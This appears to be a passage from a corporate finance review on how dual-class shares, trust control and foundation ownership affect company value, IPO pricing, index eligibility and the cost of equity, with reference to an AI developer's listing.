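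Raw averages are therefore nearly useless. In Kim and colleagues' data for 1971 to 2022, the average Q of American companies with two share classes was 0.28 higher than that of companies with one. But Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that among companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, those with two classes had a lower average Q at the initial public offering and in every later year.

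### The controller's votes and the controller's stake

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built the first comprehensive list of American companies with unequal votes and followed them from 1995 to 2002. Insiders (officers and directors) held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Because the two percentages differed, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

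In the simpler regressions, companies were worth more when insiders had more of the cash-flow rights and less when insiders had more of the votes. Companies were also worth less when the gap between insiders' votes and cash-flow rights was wider. Merely having two share classes mattered less, and its negative effect was statistically significant in only one type of regression.

Gompers and colleagues needed instruments to separate cause from selection. An instrument here is a characteristic that makes unequal votes more likely but has no other connection with a company's value. Their best candidate was whether a company was named after a person. A founder who gives a company the family name probably wants the family to stay in charge, and the name by itself shouldn't change what the business is worth. The method predicts each company's voting structure from such characteristics, then tests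 whether the predicted structure is associated with a higher or lower Q.

The instruments predicted voting structures only weakly. Gompers and colleagues had hoped to use membership of the media industry as another instrument, but found that it was directly related to Q. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) object that a family name has the same defect, because it signals the presence of a founder or family, which itself affects value.

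When instruments were used, the effect of votes almost entirely lost its statistical significance, while the effect of cash-flow rights generally kept it. The most useful comparison is among the roughly 40% of these companies where insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the cash-flow rights. Insiders had secure control of all of them, and only their cash-flow stake varied. Company value rose with that stake, and the relationship was statistically significant in three of five tests, although the instruments were again weaker than the usual standard.

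The best-supported result in this study is that, when control is secure, a company is worth more if its controller owns more of it.

### What controllers do with the money

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to study how a gap between votes and ownership might cost outside shareholders money at 503 companies between 1995 and 2003. Their main measure was the insiders' percentage of votes divided by their percentage of cash-flow rights, so insiders with 60% of the votes and 30% of the cash flows have a ratio of 2. The table gives the effect of raising this ratio by one standard deviation, which was about 1.5 to 2 depending on the sample.

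| Decision | Sample | Effect of a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar in the company is worth 8 cents less to shareholders |
| Chief executive's pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million more a year |
| Acquisitions | 410 deals by 189 companies | Low-vote shares return 1.0 percentage point less in the five days around the announcement |

Acquisitions by these companies raised the price of the buyer's low-vote shares by 1.4% on average, but a higher ratio made a fall in the price about six percentage points more likely. Among the worst-received quarter of deals, the estimated chance of withdrawal was 9.3% where the ratio was low and 0.6% where it was high. These estimates rest on few cases, since only 24 deals in the whole sample were withdrawn. Large increases in capital spending also added less to shareholder value when the ratio was high.

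The extra pay can't account for much of a governance discount. An extra $1.05 million a year, paid forever and discounted at 10%, would be worth $10.5 million, less than 1% of the assets of the median company in the pay sample. A governance discount of 10% would have to come mainly from how the controller invests.

These results are correlations. Masulis and colleagues didn't use instruments because they considered the available ones unreliable, and the result for cash is significant only at the 10% level. The ratio of insiders' votes to their ownership also doubles when they sell half their stake and keep all their votes, so the effects may come from low ownership instead of high voting power, as Adams and Ferreira point out. The ratio is undefined for a trust with votes and no shares, because it would require dividing by zero.

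Masulis and colleagues also found that, among companies where both share classes traded, those with unusually high chief executive pay tended to have a higher voting premium. This somewhat supports the traditional view, which Levit and colleagues dispute, that a high premium is a sign of private benefits.

### A larger discount in Europe

A 2010 study by Bennedsen and Nielsen found that about 24% of traded European companies had unequal votes. According to Lauterbach and Pajuste's *The Long-Term Valuation Effects of Voluntary Dual Class Share Unifications*, the study also found that this structure reduced market value by about 20% on average. Tobin's Q was 0.25 lower for these companies than for those with one vote per share.

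The discount for companies with unequal voting shares was deeper than for those using other devices that separate votes from cash flows, such as pyramids. In a pyramid, a family might own 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second. The family then controls the second company with 26% of its cash-flow rights. If only the size of the gap between votes and cash-flow rights mattered, pyramids and high-vote shares that created the same gap would carry the same discount. Investors may object more to openly unequal votes, or different kinds of owners may choose each device.

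The 20% figure doesn't transfer easily to a technology company. A discount of 20% and a shortfall of 0.25 in Q imply that the comparison companies had a Q of about 1.25. The same shortfall would reduce the value of a company that would otherwise have a Q of 3 by only about 8%.

### Young companies and mature ones

Cremers and colleagues found that their raw result reversed when they compared similar companies. They matched each of 563 companies that went public with two share classes to a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. When several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability.

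At the end of the IPO year, the companies with unequal votes had an average Q of 3.20, 14% higher than their partners' 2.81. With further controls, the premium averaged about 0.17 over the first six years, then became a discount of about 0.20 from the seventh year. The timing is uncertain, because in two of three additional tests, including one that counted intangible assets, the discount appeared only after nine years.

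Kim and Michaely found much the same in a sample that began in 1971. Young companies with two share classes were worth roughly 9% more than their peers, and this advantage disappeared as the companies matured.

Founders seem to account for most of the early premium. Cremers and colleagues found that a founder still held a top position at the IPO in 52% of the companies with unequal votes, compared with 40% of the matched companies with equal votes. Having a founder in charge made almost no difference to Q among companies with equal votes. Among those with unequal votes, it was associated with a Q about 0.70 higher than in companies with equal votes and no founder in charge. When the researchers separated founders by age, only founders aged 49 or younger were associated with a significant premium over the first six years.

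The later discount may arise because founders sell shares. Adams and Ferreira report from the same research that insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The discount in the seventh and eighth years was concentrated in companies whose wedge had widened. This fits the finding that value rises with the controller's stake.

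Another possible explanation for the early premium is that investors were so keen on certain companies that the founders could get both a high price and control, and that this enthusiasm later wore off. Cremers and colleagues found no difference in sales growth after the IPO that would justify the higher price, and they accept that both explanations may be true. Their estimates for later years cover only companies that were still listed. About 44% of the companies led by founders at the IPO were still listed eight years later, compared with about 34% of the rest.

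Family control complicates the comparison further. Adams and Ferreira cite a study of large and medium-sized American companies from 2001 to 2017, in which founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of the companies that had such shares. A discount or premium in such a sample may reflect family control as much as unequal voting rights.

### Companies that change their votes

A company that switches from one share class to two can be compared with itself before the switch. Kim and colleagues studied 186 such switches and 224 unifications between 1971 and 2022. For each, they measured the change in Q and subtracted the change over the same years at companies that kept their structure. If Q was moving in parallel in the two groups beforehand, any later difference may be due to the change in structure.

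The groups did move in parallel. In the year companies switched to unequal votes, their Q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept one class of shares. It stayed higher for about five years, then declined, and the advantage was gone after ten years.

Differences in exchange rules made a second test possible. In the early 1980s the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq allowed unequal votes, while the New York Stock Exchange still did not. Kim and colleagues matched 22 companies that switched to unequal votes on the first two exchanges with similar New York companies. Five to eleven quarters later, Tobin's Q had risen by about 0.28 more for the companies that switched than for their matches.

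Their explanation is that founders work harder on things useful only to their own company when shareholders can't take the benefits and then replace them. The drawback grows over time, as the secure founder extracts more from the company. Consistent with the first part of this explanation, citations to the companies' patents rose after a switch to unequal votes and fell after a unification. The effects on both Q and patents were concentrated in industries whose workers and equipment are hard to use elsewhere. Kim and Michaely had reported that innovation weakened as companies with unequal votes matured, but they compared those companies with others, whereas the newer study follows the same companies before and after a switch.

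Selection could produce the same rise and fall in Q, but in Kim and colleagues' model this would require founders with secure control to make less effort than other founders, and the patent results suggest the opposite. Still, a board might adopt a second class of shares because it knows of a promising project that investors haven't yet priced, and parallel trends before the switch wouldn't reveal this. The evidence is also partly historical, since many companies switched during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, and American exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes since 1994.

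Investors' immediate reactions also depended on how long a company had been listed. Shares of companies listed for 12 years or less gained an average of 2.9% around the announcement of a switch to unequal votes. The return was 3.5 percentage points lower at companies listed for longer, which made it slightly negative.

In a 2025 study reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, Moortgat and colleagues found a similar split in 1930s Belgium, where companies with unequal votes made up half of the stock market's value. The exchange tried to shame these companies by printing one asterisk beside those that had unequal votes from the start and two beside those that had introduced them later. Shares in the two-asterisk companies fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose when Parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934. Shares in the one-asterisk companies did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly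 on the abolition. Adams and Ferreira caution that all these shares reacted to the same few events, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Value after unification

If unequal votes reduce the value of shareholders' investments, unifying the share classes should restore some of that value. Lauterbach and Pajuste compared 121 companies in seven Western European countries that voluntarily unified their shares between 1996 and 2009 with 190 companies that kept unequal votes. By the end of the year after unification, the unified companies' Tobin's Q had risen by 0.25 relative to the comparison group. Two years later, the gain had shrunk to about 0.16.

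The average gain combines two very different results. Where the controlling shareholders kept all their shares, the gain was 0.29, about the size of Bennedsen and Nielsen's discount. Where they sold some or all of their shares in the year of the unification or the next, the lasting gain was close to zero. Lauterbach and Pajuste suspect that some controllers took advantage of inflated prices to sell. When they compared each company with a closely matched one, the gain where controllers kept their shares was still about 0.30, but the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

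Equal votes may not explain all of this gain. Lauterbach and Pajuste cite earlier research in which 41% of the unifying companies later issued new shares. According to that research, mature companies with unequal votes have trouble raising money, so controllers give up their extra votes when they have attractive investments to finance. The prospect of those investments would raise Q by itself. The finding still matters for the cost of equity because it suggests that some controllers thought unequal votes made new shares expensive to sell.

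Companies that unify their share classes often make other changes. *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* reports that they add takeover defenses afterwards and make their boards more independent. Comparing a company's value before and after unification therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

American studies have found different effects of unification on company value. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of companies that went public in the 1990s, in which the 37 that unified within five years earned abnormal returns of 5% to 6% around the time of unification. Kim and colleagues found that Q fell after a unification and took more than five years to recover. The fall occurred only at companies without a sunset provision, a clause that ends unequal votes after a set time or when the founder transfers shares. They suggest that founders with a sunset provision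 expected to lose control and had made less of a personal investment in the company, so less was lost when it unified.

Company age may explain part of the disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' data, share prices reacted 5.2 percentage points more favorably to unifications at companies listed for more than 12 years than at younger ones. The European companies that unified their shares may have been mostly older ones, where secure control was no longer useful.

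### The size of the governance discount

| Type of company | Value compared with one share, one vote | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newly listed American company | 9% to 14% higher | Kim and Michaely; Cremers and colleagues |
| American company listed for seven years or more | Q lower by 0.15 to 0.23, or about 8% to 12% at a Q of 2 | Cremers and colleagues |
| European listed company | About 20% lower | Bennedsen and Nielsen |

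The governance discount runs from about −14% to 20%. If investors require a 10% return under one share, one vote, the effective cost of equity would be between 8.8% and 12.5%. Both ends of the range are probably too far from zero to be the effect of votes alone. The −14% may partly reflect that popular companies can keep control more easily, and the 20% may partly reflect lower values caused by family ownership.

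Adams and Ferreira concluded in 2026, as they had almost twenty years before, that the evidence on value is inconclusive. Most estimates of the effect of unequal votes on the value of mature companies are negative, and the losses are larger where the controller owns less of the company. But the evidence doesn't support a discount for every company with unequal votes.

### Controllers with no economic stake

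The early premium seems to depend on founders, so whether a company controlled by a trust could earn it depends on what the founders' votes protected. Kim and colleagues attribute the premium to the special effort founders make when nobody can dismiss them. A trust that elects most of the board can dismiss a founder through its directors, so founders who doubt the trustees' support might hold back just as they would under ordinary shareholders.

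However, unequal votes may protect companies from takeovers more than they protect chief executives from dismissal. Adams and Ferreira review a 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman that matched each of 79 companies with unequal votes to two comparison companies. Buyers acquired 16% of the companies with unequal votes and 32% of the comparison companies. But chief executives lost or left their jobs for reasons other than an acquisition at nearly the same rate, 7.0% a year in one group and 7.6% in the other. Adams and Ferreira found no sign in their own larger sample that chief executives stay longer when votes are unequal. If young companies benefit from being free to plan without fear of a takeover, a trust can provide that freedom as well as a founder can.

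The evidence on mature companies is harder to apply to a company controlled by a trust without owners. Gompers and colleagues' results, extended to a controller with no cash-flow rights, would predict the lowest values of all. But insiders held at least 23% of the cash-flow rights in three quarters of the companies in Masulis and colleagues' main sample, so a stake of zero is well outside what these studies observed. The lower values are usually explained by insiders' temptation to profit at other shareholders' expense, which may not apply to a trust without owners. Foundation-controlled companies are therefore a closer comparison than founder-controlled ones.

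The finding that controllers rarely give up unequal votes, even when shareholders would gain, probably applies more broadly. Only about 18% of the companies that Cremers and colleagues studied switched to equal votes within nine years. Suppose switching would raise a company's value from 100 to 110. A founder with 15% of the cash-flow rights would gain 1.5, and would refuse if control were worth more than that to them. A trust with no shares would gain nothing, so even a large governance discount would give it no financial reason to give up control.

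## Required returns, IPO pricing and the investor base

Comparisons of company value can't show whether shares are cheap because investors expect smaller payouts or because they demand a higher return. Under the argument for trust control, investors have no reason to demand a higher return. Testing that claim requires evidence on returns.

### Working back from analysts' forecasts

The implied cost of equity is the rate of return at which the payouts that analysts forecast are worth exactly the current share price. Suppose a share costs 100, and analysts forecast a dividend of 4 next year and growth of 5% a year after that. The price of such a share equals the next dividend divided by the cost of equity minus the growth rate:

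100 = 4 / (k − 0.05), so k = 9%

This estimate depends on the forecasts but, unlike a past return, not on how the company later performed. If investors expect growth of 5% but analysts forecast 6%, the same calculation gives 10%.

Such errors do little harm when they are equally large at every company, but they mislead if analysts are more optimistic about companies whose controllers have a wide wedge. In the earlier example, a company could pay 100 a year but its controller gives up 15, so investors who require 10% pay 850 for it. Analysts who overlook the 15 would forecast payouts of 100, and the implied cost of equity would be 100 / 850, or 11.8%. That is the company's effective cost of equity, but its investors still require only 10%. A high estimate can therefore result from costly control even when investors don't require a higher return.

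Guedhami and Mishra (2009), in *Excess Control, Corporate Governance and Implied Cost of Equity*, applied the method to 1,207 companies in nine Asian and 13 Western European countries and found that the implied cost of equity rose with the wedge. The relationship remained after they controlled for other company characteristics and countries' legal institutions, so weak legal systems that produce both wide wedges and expensive equity don't fully explain it.

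Later data for 21 countries show the same pattern, with a smaller effect where legal and other institutions are stronger. If that holds more widely, the effect should be fairly small in the United States. Guedhami and Mishra's data cover only 1996, and part of the effect may come from controllers' low ownership rather than their votes.

Control can also change the required return by changing how a company invests. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka of 142 American companies that switched from one share class to two between 1978 and 1998. At companies where insiders then sold at least 2% of the equity, the shares' sensitivity to market movements rose from below the industry norm to about the norm. If a share that used to move 0.8% for every 1% move in the market now moves 1%, and investors demand an extra five percentage points a year for bearing market risk,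 their required return rises by one percentage point.

Shareholders may still have gained, because profitability rose at the same companies. The researchers attribute the increase to insiders becoming more willing to take risks when they had less of their own wealth at stake.

### Prices at the initial public offering

Underpricing is the rise in a company's share price from the initial public offering (IPO) price to the close of the first day of trading. If a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and they close at $22, it has missed out on $20 million that investors would apparently have paid.

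Smart and Zutter (2003), in *Control as a motivation for underpricing*, studied 2,622 American IPOs from 1990 to 1998, 253 of them by companies with more than one share class. First-day returns averaged 11.9% for these companies and 13.7% for the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. After controls for size, industry, underwriter and other characteristics, the companies with more than one share class had 2.9 percentage points less underpricing, worth about $3.8 million to the average such company. The estimate was similar, though less certain, when they compared companies of the same size.

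Their explanation builds on a theory by Brennan and Franks. Managers who fear losing control may set a low offer price so that investors apply for more shares than are available. The managers can then favor small applicants over large ones, and scattered shareholders are less likely to challenge them. Managers with secure votes don't need this protection, so they can set a higher offer price.

Ownership after the IPO fits the theory that companies underprice their shares to deter large investors. Institutions held 28.2% of the shares of companies with several share classes and 19.7% of the shares of single-class companies. But Smart and Zutter doubt that this aim could justify so much underpricing, because those investors can buy shares in the market later.

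The saving was also smaller than the cost of the lower valuations that companies with unequal votes received after their IPOs. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, followed the same IPOs for five years. At the end of the first financial year, investors paid about 18.9 times earnings for profitable companies with unequal votes and 20.8 times for those with equal votes, a discount of about 9%. A discount persisted in each of the next five years, and in most tests it remained after adjusting for industry, size, growth and profitability.

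Together, the two results show what an issuer might have lost. Suppose a company with equal votes closes its first day at 100 after 13.7% underpricing, so it sold its shares at 88.0. A company with the same earnings and unequal votes closes at 90.6. Its underpricing was 2.9 percentage points lower, so it sold its shares at 90.6 / 1.108 = 81.8. It raised about 7% less per share, even though its first-day buyers gained less.

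Smart and colleagues found little evidence that investors who bought after the IPO earned abnormal returns, or that companies with unequal voting rights carried more market risk. These companies' return on assets was also no different. This suggests that the original owners paid for control by accepting a lower issue price.

A modestly higher required return could still have gone undetected. Earnings were about 5.3% of the share price at companies with unequal votes and 4.8% at the others. If earnings grew equally fast in both groups and all of them reached shareholders, returns would differ by half a percentage point a year, or about 1.5 points over three years. The estimated three-year abnormal return on the shares of companies with unequal votes ranged from about −8% to 31%, depending on the benchmark, which is too imprecise to detect a difference that small.

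The valuation discount also conflicts with the early premium that Cremers and colleagues found in a longer sample. Adams and Ferreira suggest that the types of company may explain the conflict. The 1990s group included many businesses that a parent company had partly sold off, and few founder-led technology companies.

### Returns after the offering

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports returns for 9,253 American IPOs from 1980 to 2024, measured from the first closing price for up to three years. To adjust for the type of stock, he subtracts the return of a company with a similar market value and book-to-market ratio that has been listed for at least five years and has not recently sold new shares.

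| Type of IPO | Number | First-day return | Three-year return | Relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several classes | 309 | 33.1% | 42.7% | 13.8 points | 18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 31.0% | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, several classes | 615 | 12.9% | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, one class | 5,304 | 11.9% | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

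Technology companies with several share classes returned about 12.6% a year, against 6.2% for those with one. In Ritter's averages, companies with several classes also had slightly higher first-day returns. This differs from Smart and Zutter's study, but Ritter's averages cover a longer period and don't control for size or underwriter.

A high realized return can have several causes. Suppose investors pay 100 for a share that pays no dividends and is worth 152 three years later. If they required 10% a year, they expected it to reach only 133, and the company may have had good luck. Or they may have been too pessimistic. At 10% a year, a share likely to reach 152 should have sold for 114, so the company sold its stock about 12% too cheaply. Or investors may have required 15% a year, in which case they expected the share to reach 152.

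Only the last explanation means that investors required a high return. First-day underpricing can't account for Ritter's three-year figures, because they are measured from the first closing price, but underpricing that lasts longer than a day could.

A high required return is unlikely to explain most of the technology result. If investors demanded extra compensation for missing votes, companies outside technology should show a similar difference, but theirs is only 1.7 points. A high required return should also lower the initial price, but Cremers and colleagues found an early premium. High prices followed by high returns suggest that these companies did better than investors expected.

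The two groups also differ in when they went public. By Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the technology IPOs with several share classes were in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of those with one class. The single-class group has more companies from the technology bubble of 1999 and 2000, while the other group has more from 2021, just before technology shares fell sharply. These differences could distort the result in either direction. The averages also count every IPO equally, so a few very successful companies among 309 can raise the figure a lot.

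Family control complicates comparisons of returns as well as of company value. Adams and Ferreira note that Anderson and colleagues' 2001–2017 study of family control also compared returns. Where a family controlled a company through unequal votes, low-vote shareholders earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders of single-class companies without a controlling family. Shareholders of family companies with one share class earned a smaller extra return, and those of companies with unequal votes but no family control earned none. The extra return seems to be associated more with family control than with unequal votes.

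Anderson and colleagues suggest that the extra return of 2.5 percentage points compensates investors for the risk that the family will take value from them. Adams and Ferreira reply that skilled founders could produce the same returns. The size of the extra return supports their doubt. If investors required 12.5% instead of 10% on a constant payout, the share price would be 20% lower, a larger discount than most American studies of company value have found, so investors probably didn't demand the whole 2.5 points in advance.

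Other American evidence is also inconclusive. Gompers and colleagues found no reliable abnormal returns at the companies with unequal votes in their sample. Reddy reviewed American studies, in work summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), and concluded that these companies have lower valuations on average but better operating results, and that their low-vote shares return at least as much as shares of similar companies with equal votes. Investors may therefore be discounting the shares too heavily, or they may be demanding a somewhat higher return. In either case, an issuer would receive a lower price.

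### Investors who stay away

Some investors dislike unequal votes enough to hold less of the stock. Kim and colleagues studied 45 countries and found that institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, owned less of companies with several share classes than of similar companies with one. Companies with unequal votes also had lower valuations relative to their peers when institutional investors had a larger presence. Local investors and active managers, who choose their own stocks, accounted for most of this effect.

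These results seem to contradict the high institutional ownership that Smart and Zutter found, but they studied newly listed American companies in the 1990s, while the 45-country study covers companies of all ages from 2001 to 2016. Institutions may buy into a promising IPO despite its voting structure and reduce their holdings later.

The international study found a valuation discount of about 4% outside the United States, no average discount within it, and no abnormal long-run returns. If a higher required return explained the entire 4% discount, a 10% cost of equity would rise to only about 10.4%. As with the IPO data, a test of long-run returns could easily miss an effect of that size.

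Investors who buy the shares may still object to unequal votes. Adams and Ferreira report that Field and Lowry found mutual funds less likely to support directors at newly listed companies with unequal votes, especially where the wedge was wide. Founders who have other sources of money can more easily ignore such objections. Adams and Ferreira also review a study by Aggarwal and colleagues, which found that founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money available for their industry.

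This bargaining power creates the same selection problem as in the valuation studies and can hide the price of control. Suppose a popular company could sell its shares at 120 with equal votes, while its peers sell at 100. If the founder insists on control and investors pay only 110, the company's shares still sell for more than its peers', even though control has lowered their price by 10.

### Index rules

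An index fund holds the stocks in its index regardless of its managers' views of each company, so the index provider decides whether the fund can own a company with unequal voting rights. The question became urgent in 2017, when Snap, the developer of Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares in its IPO. Davis Polk's *S&P Dow Jones reopens its indices to companies with multiple share classes* (2023) describes how the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds, and other investors lobbied index providers to bar such shares.

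That July, FTSE Russell announced that public shareholders would have to hold at least 5% of a company's votes. A few days later, S&P Dow Jones Indices closed the S&P Composite 1500, which includes the S&P 500, to new companies with multiple share classes but let existing members stay. According to IR Impact's *Industry view* (2017), S&P noted that the index already had stricter entry rules than its broader indices, including a requirement for positive earnings.

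The FTSE Russell rule was much milder, requiring the public to hold 5% of the votes. If insiders own all of a company's ten-vote shares and the public owns all of its one-vote shares, the public reaches that threshold once it owns about 35% of the capital. A company that sells the public only non-voting shares fails the test however much of its capital the public owns.

MSCI, a third large index provider, consulted investors for ten months and then kept companies with unequal votes in its main indexes. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, supported one share, one vote but argued that policymakers should set such standards, because an index ought to represent the whole market.

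The exclusions seem to have had little effect on prices. Kim and colleagues found that the shares of the few American companies affected by FTSE Russell's announcement fell by about 1%. If the whole fall reflected a higher required return, a 10% cost of equity would rise to 10.1%. Investors may have expected part of the news, so the full effect could be somewhat larger. Merton's model also predicts a small effect for well-known companies.

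S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) reversed its policy in April 2023 after another consultation. Companies with multiple share classes again became eligible for the S&P 500 if they met its other requirements.

Those requirements are now a bigger obstacle for a young AI company than its voting structure. A newly public company must normally trade for 12 months and make at least 10% of its shares available to public investors before it can join the index. It must also have made a profit in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered relaxing these rules for the largest companies but decided in June 2026 to keep them.

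The Russell indexes still require that investors who are free to trade their shares hold at least 5% of a company's votes. Because the test is based on the percentage of votes, a company might pass it even if a trust elects most of the directors with a single share. In May 2026, FTSE Russell (2026) introduced faster entry for the largest IPOs, which can join after the fifth day of trading. Subject to certain conditions, these companies can remain eligible even if they fall below the voting minimum or the minimum for publicly available shares.

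Control by a trust need not keep a company out of major indexes. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (Business Standard, November 2026) reported that Anthropic could join the Russell 1000 on 11 December and the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December.

Index funds may initially buy little of a company that makes only a small fraction of its shares available to the public. According to Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), a company's weight in most indexes depends on the value of its publicly available shares. A $1 trillion company with 6% of its shares available is weighted as if it were worth $60 billion, and its weight grows as other holders become free to sell.

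Index funds add to demand for the shares, but their purchases do not show that investors approve of trust control, because the funds would buy the same shares under any eligible voting structure. Active managers can still refuse to buy unless the price is low enough.

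## Companies controlled by foundations and charitable trusts

Denmark has the longest experience with foundation-controlled companies, which are the closest established parallel to a trust-controlled AI developer. Eisenberg (2026), in *Fondseje skaber værdi og job*, counts about 1,400 Danish foundations that own 14,000 companies. *How on Earth* (2019) reports that foundations have less than half of the ownership rights but most of the votes at the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

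The same is true of the chocolate maker Hershey in the United States, where such companies are rare. A 1969 tax law effectively barred American private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The trust that controls Hershey supports a school and is exempt from that limit.

### What the controller gains and loses

A founder can usually sell control of a company and keep the money, but a foundation's charter often requires it to keep control. A court or regulator may also be able to block a sale that the foundation's board wants. If the foundation does sell, it must use the proceeds for its purpose, because nobody owns the foundation.

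*Corporate Purpose and Democratic Theory* describes the usual design. A foundation holds the voting shares, and its board checks whether the company's directors are pursuing the company's purpose. The rights to the profits belong to the same foundation or to a second one. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns more than 90% of the capital, but a separate partnership of industrial trustees casts nearly all the votes.

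A controller's incentives depend heavily on whether it relies on dividends. In the earlier example, a company could pay its shareholders 100 a year but gives up 15 for its controller's purposes. A foundation with 30% of the cash-flow rights loses 4.5 of that 15, which it could have spent on grants. It should agree to the spending only if that does more good, by the foundation's own standards, than 4.5 of grants would. A trust without shares loses nothing, so it could agree to spending that does hardly any good. Its restraint has to come from its founding documents, its trustees' judgment, or the knowledge that the company will need investors again.

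| Controller | Its own loss when the company gives up 100 | Who could benefit personally | Can it sell control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with 30% of the cash-flow rights | 30 | The founder and family | Usually |
| Foundation with 30% of the cash-flow rights | 30, out of its grants | Board members, and sometimes the founder's descendants | Rarely |
| Trust without shares | 0 | Trustees | Rarely |

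Private benefits should be smaller under a foundation or trust than under a founder, but board members may still receive fees, standing and influence over jobs. In 2011 a former president of the Hershey Trust Company, which manages the school's trust, sued it, alleging that board members had misused the trust's money. He withdrew the suit because of ill health. Pennsylvania's attorney general closed an investigation in 2013 without a finding of wrongdoing but required the company to agree to reforms. In 2016 the attorney general's office asked the company to remove three board members over apparent violations of that agreement.

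The voting premium should be close to zero however large these benefits are, because nobody can win control by buying votes.

The governance discount depends on neither of these. Shareholders who lose 15 a year are equally badly off whether the money goes to a foundation's mission or to a founder's relatives. But the discount could be negative if employees and customers trust a company more because its controller can't sell it to the highest bidder.

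A foundation that wants to keep a large stake can also make it harder for its company to raise new equity. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's capital. A foundation at that minimum has to buy 51% of every new share issue, or 15.3 billion kroner of a 30-billion-kroner issue. The Carlsberg Foundation then lowered the minimum to 25% of the capital while keeping a majority of the votes. In 2008 Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and the foundation's stake fell to about 30%. A trust that elects directors through a single special share avoids this problem because new shares don't weaken its control.

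### Performance in Denmark and Germany

Comparisons mostly do not find that foundation-controlled companies perform worse than other companies. Economists who study conflicts between owners and managers would expect them to do worse, because no one at the top gets rich from higher profits and no outsider can take over the company and replace poor managers.

Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared Danish companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange in which foundations held a majority of the votes with other listed Danish companies. The foundation-controlled companies did no worse in risk-adjusted stock returns, accounting profitability or market value relative to assets. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied the largest Danish companies, including unlisted ones, and also found no disadvantage from foundation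 ownership. Herrmann and Franke (2002), in *Performance and Policy of Foundation-Owned Firms in Germany*, compared German foundation-owned companies with ordinary corporations and also did not find the predicted underperformance.

For the cost of equity, the result on market value matters most, because shares can earn normal returns even when they trade at a large governance discount. Normal accounting profits suggest that managers run the business well, but a foundation could still make the company turn down profitable projects, and the forgone profits don't appear in the accounts. If shareholders expected to lose a lot in this way, the company's market value should be lower than that of its peers.

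The Danish stock market is small, and a handful of foundations control a large part of it. With so few companies, a study can easily miss a governance discount of 5% or 10%. A finding of no significant difference is therefore much better evidence against a discount of 40% than against one of 5%.

Foundation-controlled companies also tend to be financed more cautiously. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that the Danish ones had less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Low debt makes shares safer, which reduces the return that investors require. Suppose investors want 8% for the risk of the business itself and lenders charge 4%. Ignoring taxes, the required return on the shares is:

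required return on equity = 8% + (debt / equity) × (8% − 4%)

The required return on equity is 10% when debt equals half the value of the equity, and 8.4% when it equals a tenth. The second company's cost of equity is lower only because it has less debt relative to equity, and the average cost of all its capital is 8% in both cases. A low cost of equity at a foundation-controlled company that borrows cautiously would therefore not show that investors like foundation control, unless the comparison allowed for debt.

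Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour*, found that Danish foundation-owned companies kept their employees longer and paid them better than other companies did. These practices could cost shareholders money or earn it back through employees' loyalty and experience. The other Danish studies found ordinary profits at foundation-owned companies, which suggests that the practices roughly pay for themselves.

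### Which companies foundations end up with

Successful founders create most of these foundations and give them successful companies. *Coloplast-ejer giver magt og formue til ny fond* (Vestergaard and Schmidt, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Niels Peter Louis-Hansen, an heir to the medical-products company Coloplast, had permission to transfer much of his fortune to a new foundation. It would be the largest new Danish charitable foundation in decades.

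This kind of selection can hide a loss of value, as it can with popular companies whose founders keep control. If founders hand over only companies worth 15% more than their peers, and foundation control then reduces their value by 10%, these companies will still be worth 3.5% more than their peers.

Not every company comes under foundation ownership this way. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is passing to foundation ownership under the new name Knoa Pharma (Steen Thomsen, *Verdens værste virksomhed overgår til fondseje*, Børsen, 2026). Its bankruptcy led to the change, so a future study that included it would have the opposite problem.

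Survivorship can also bias the results in either direction. If foundations have to sell their worst companies, those companies leave the foundation group and the rest look better. But foundations may also keep weak businesses running that other owners would have sold or closed, in which case the comparison group loses its worst companies. Because foundation-controlled companies survive longer, the second effect could be important in Denmark.

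### The distance between foundation and company

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) avoided part of the selection problem by comparing 113 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with one another from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's board was from the running of its company, for instance by whether the foundation and the company had different board members. Companies whose foundations were more distant performed better, and the result held up in several tests.

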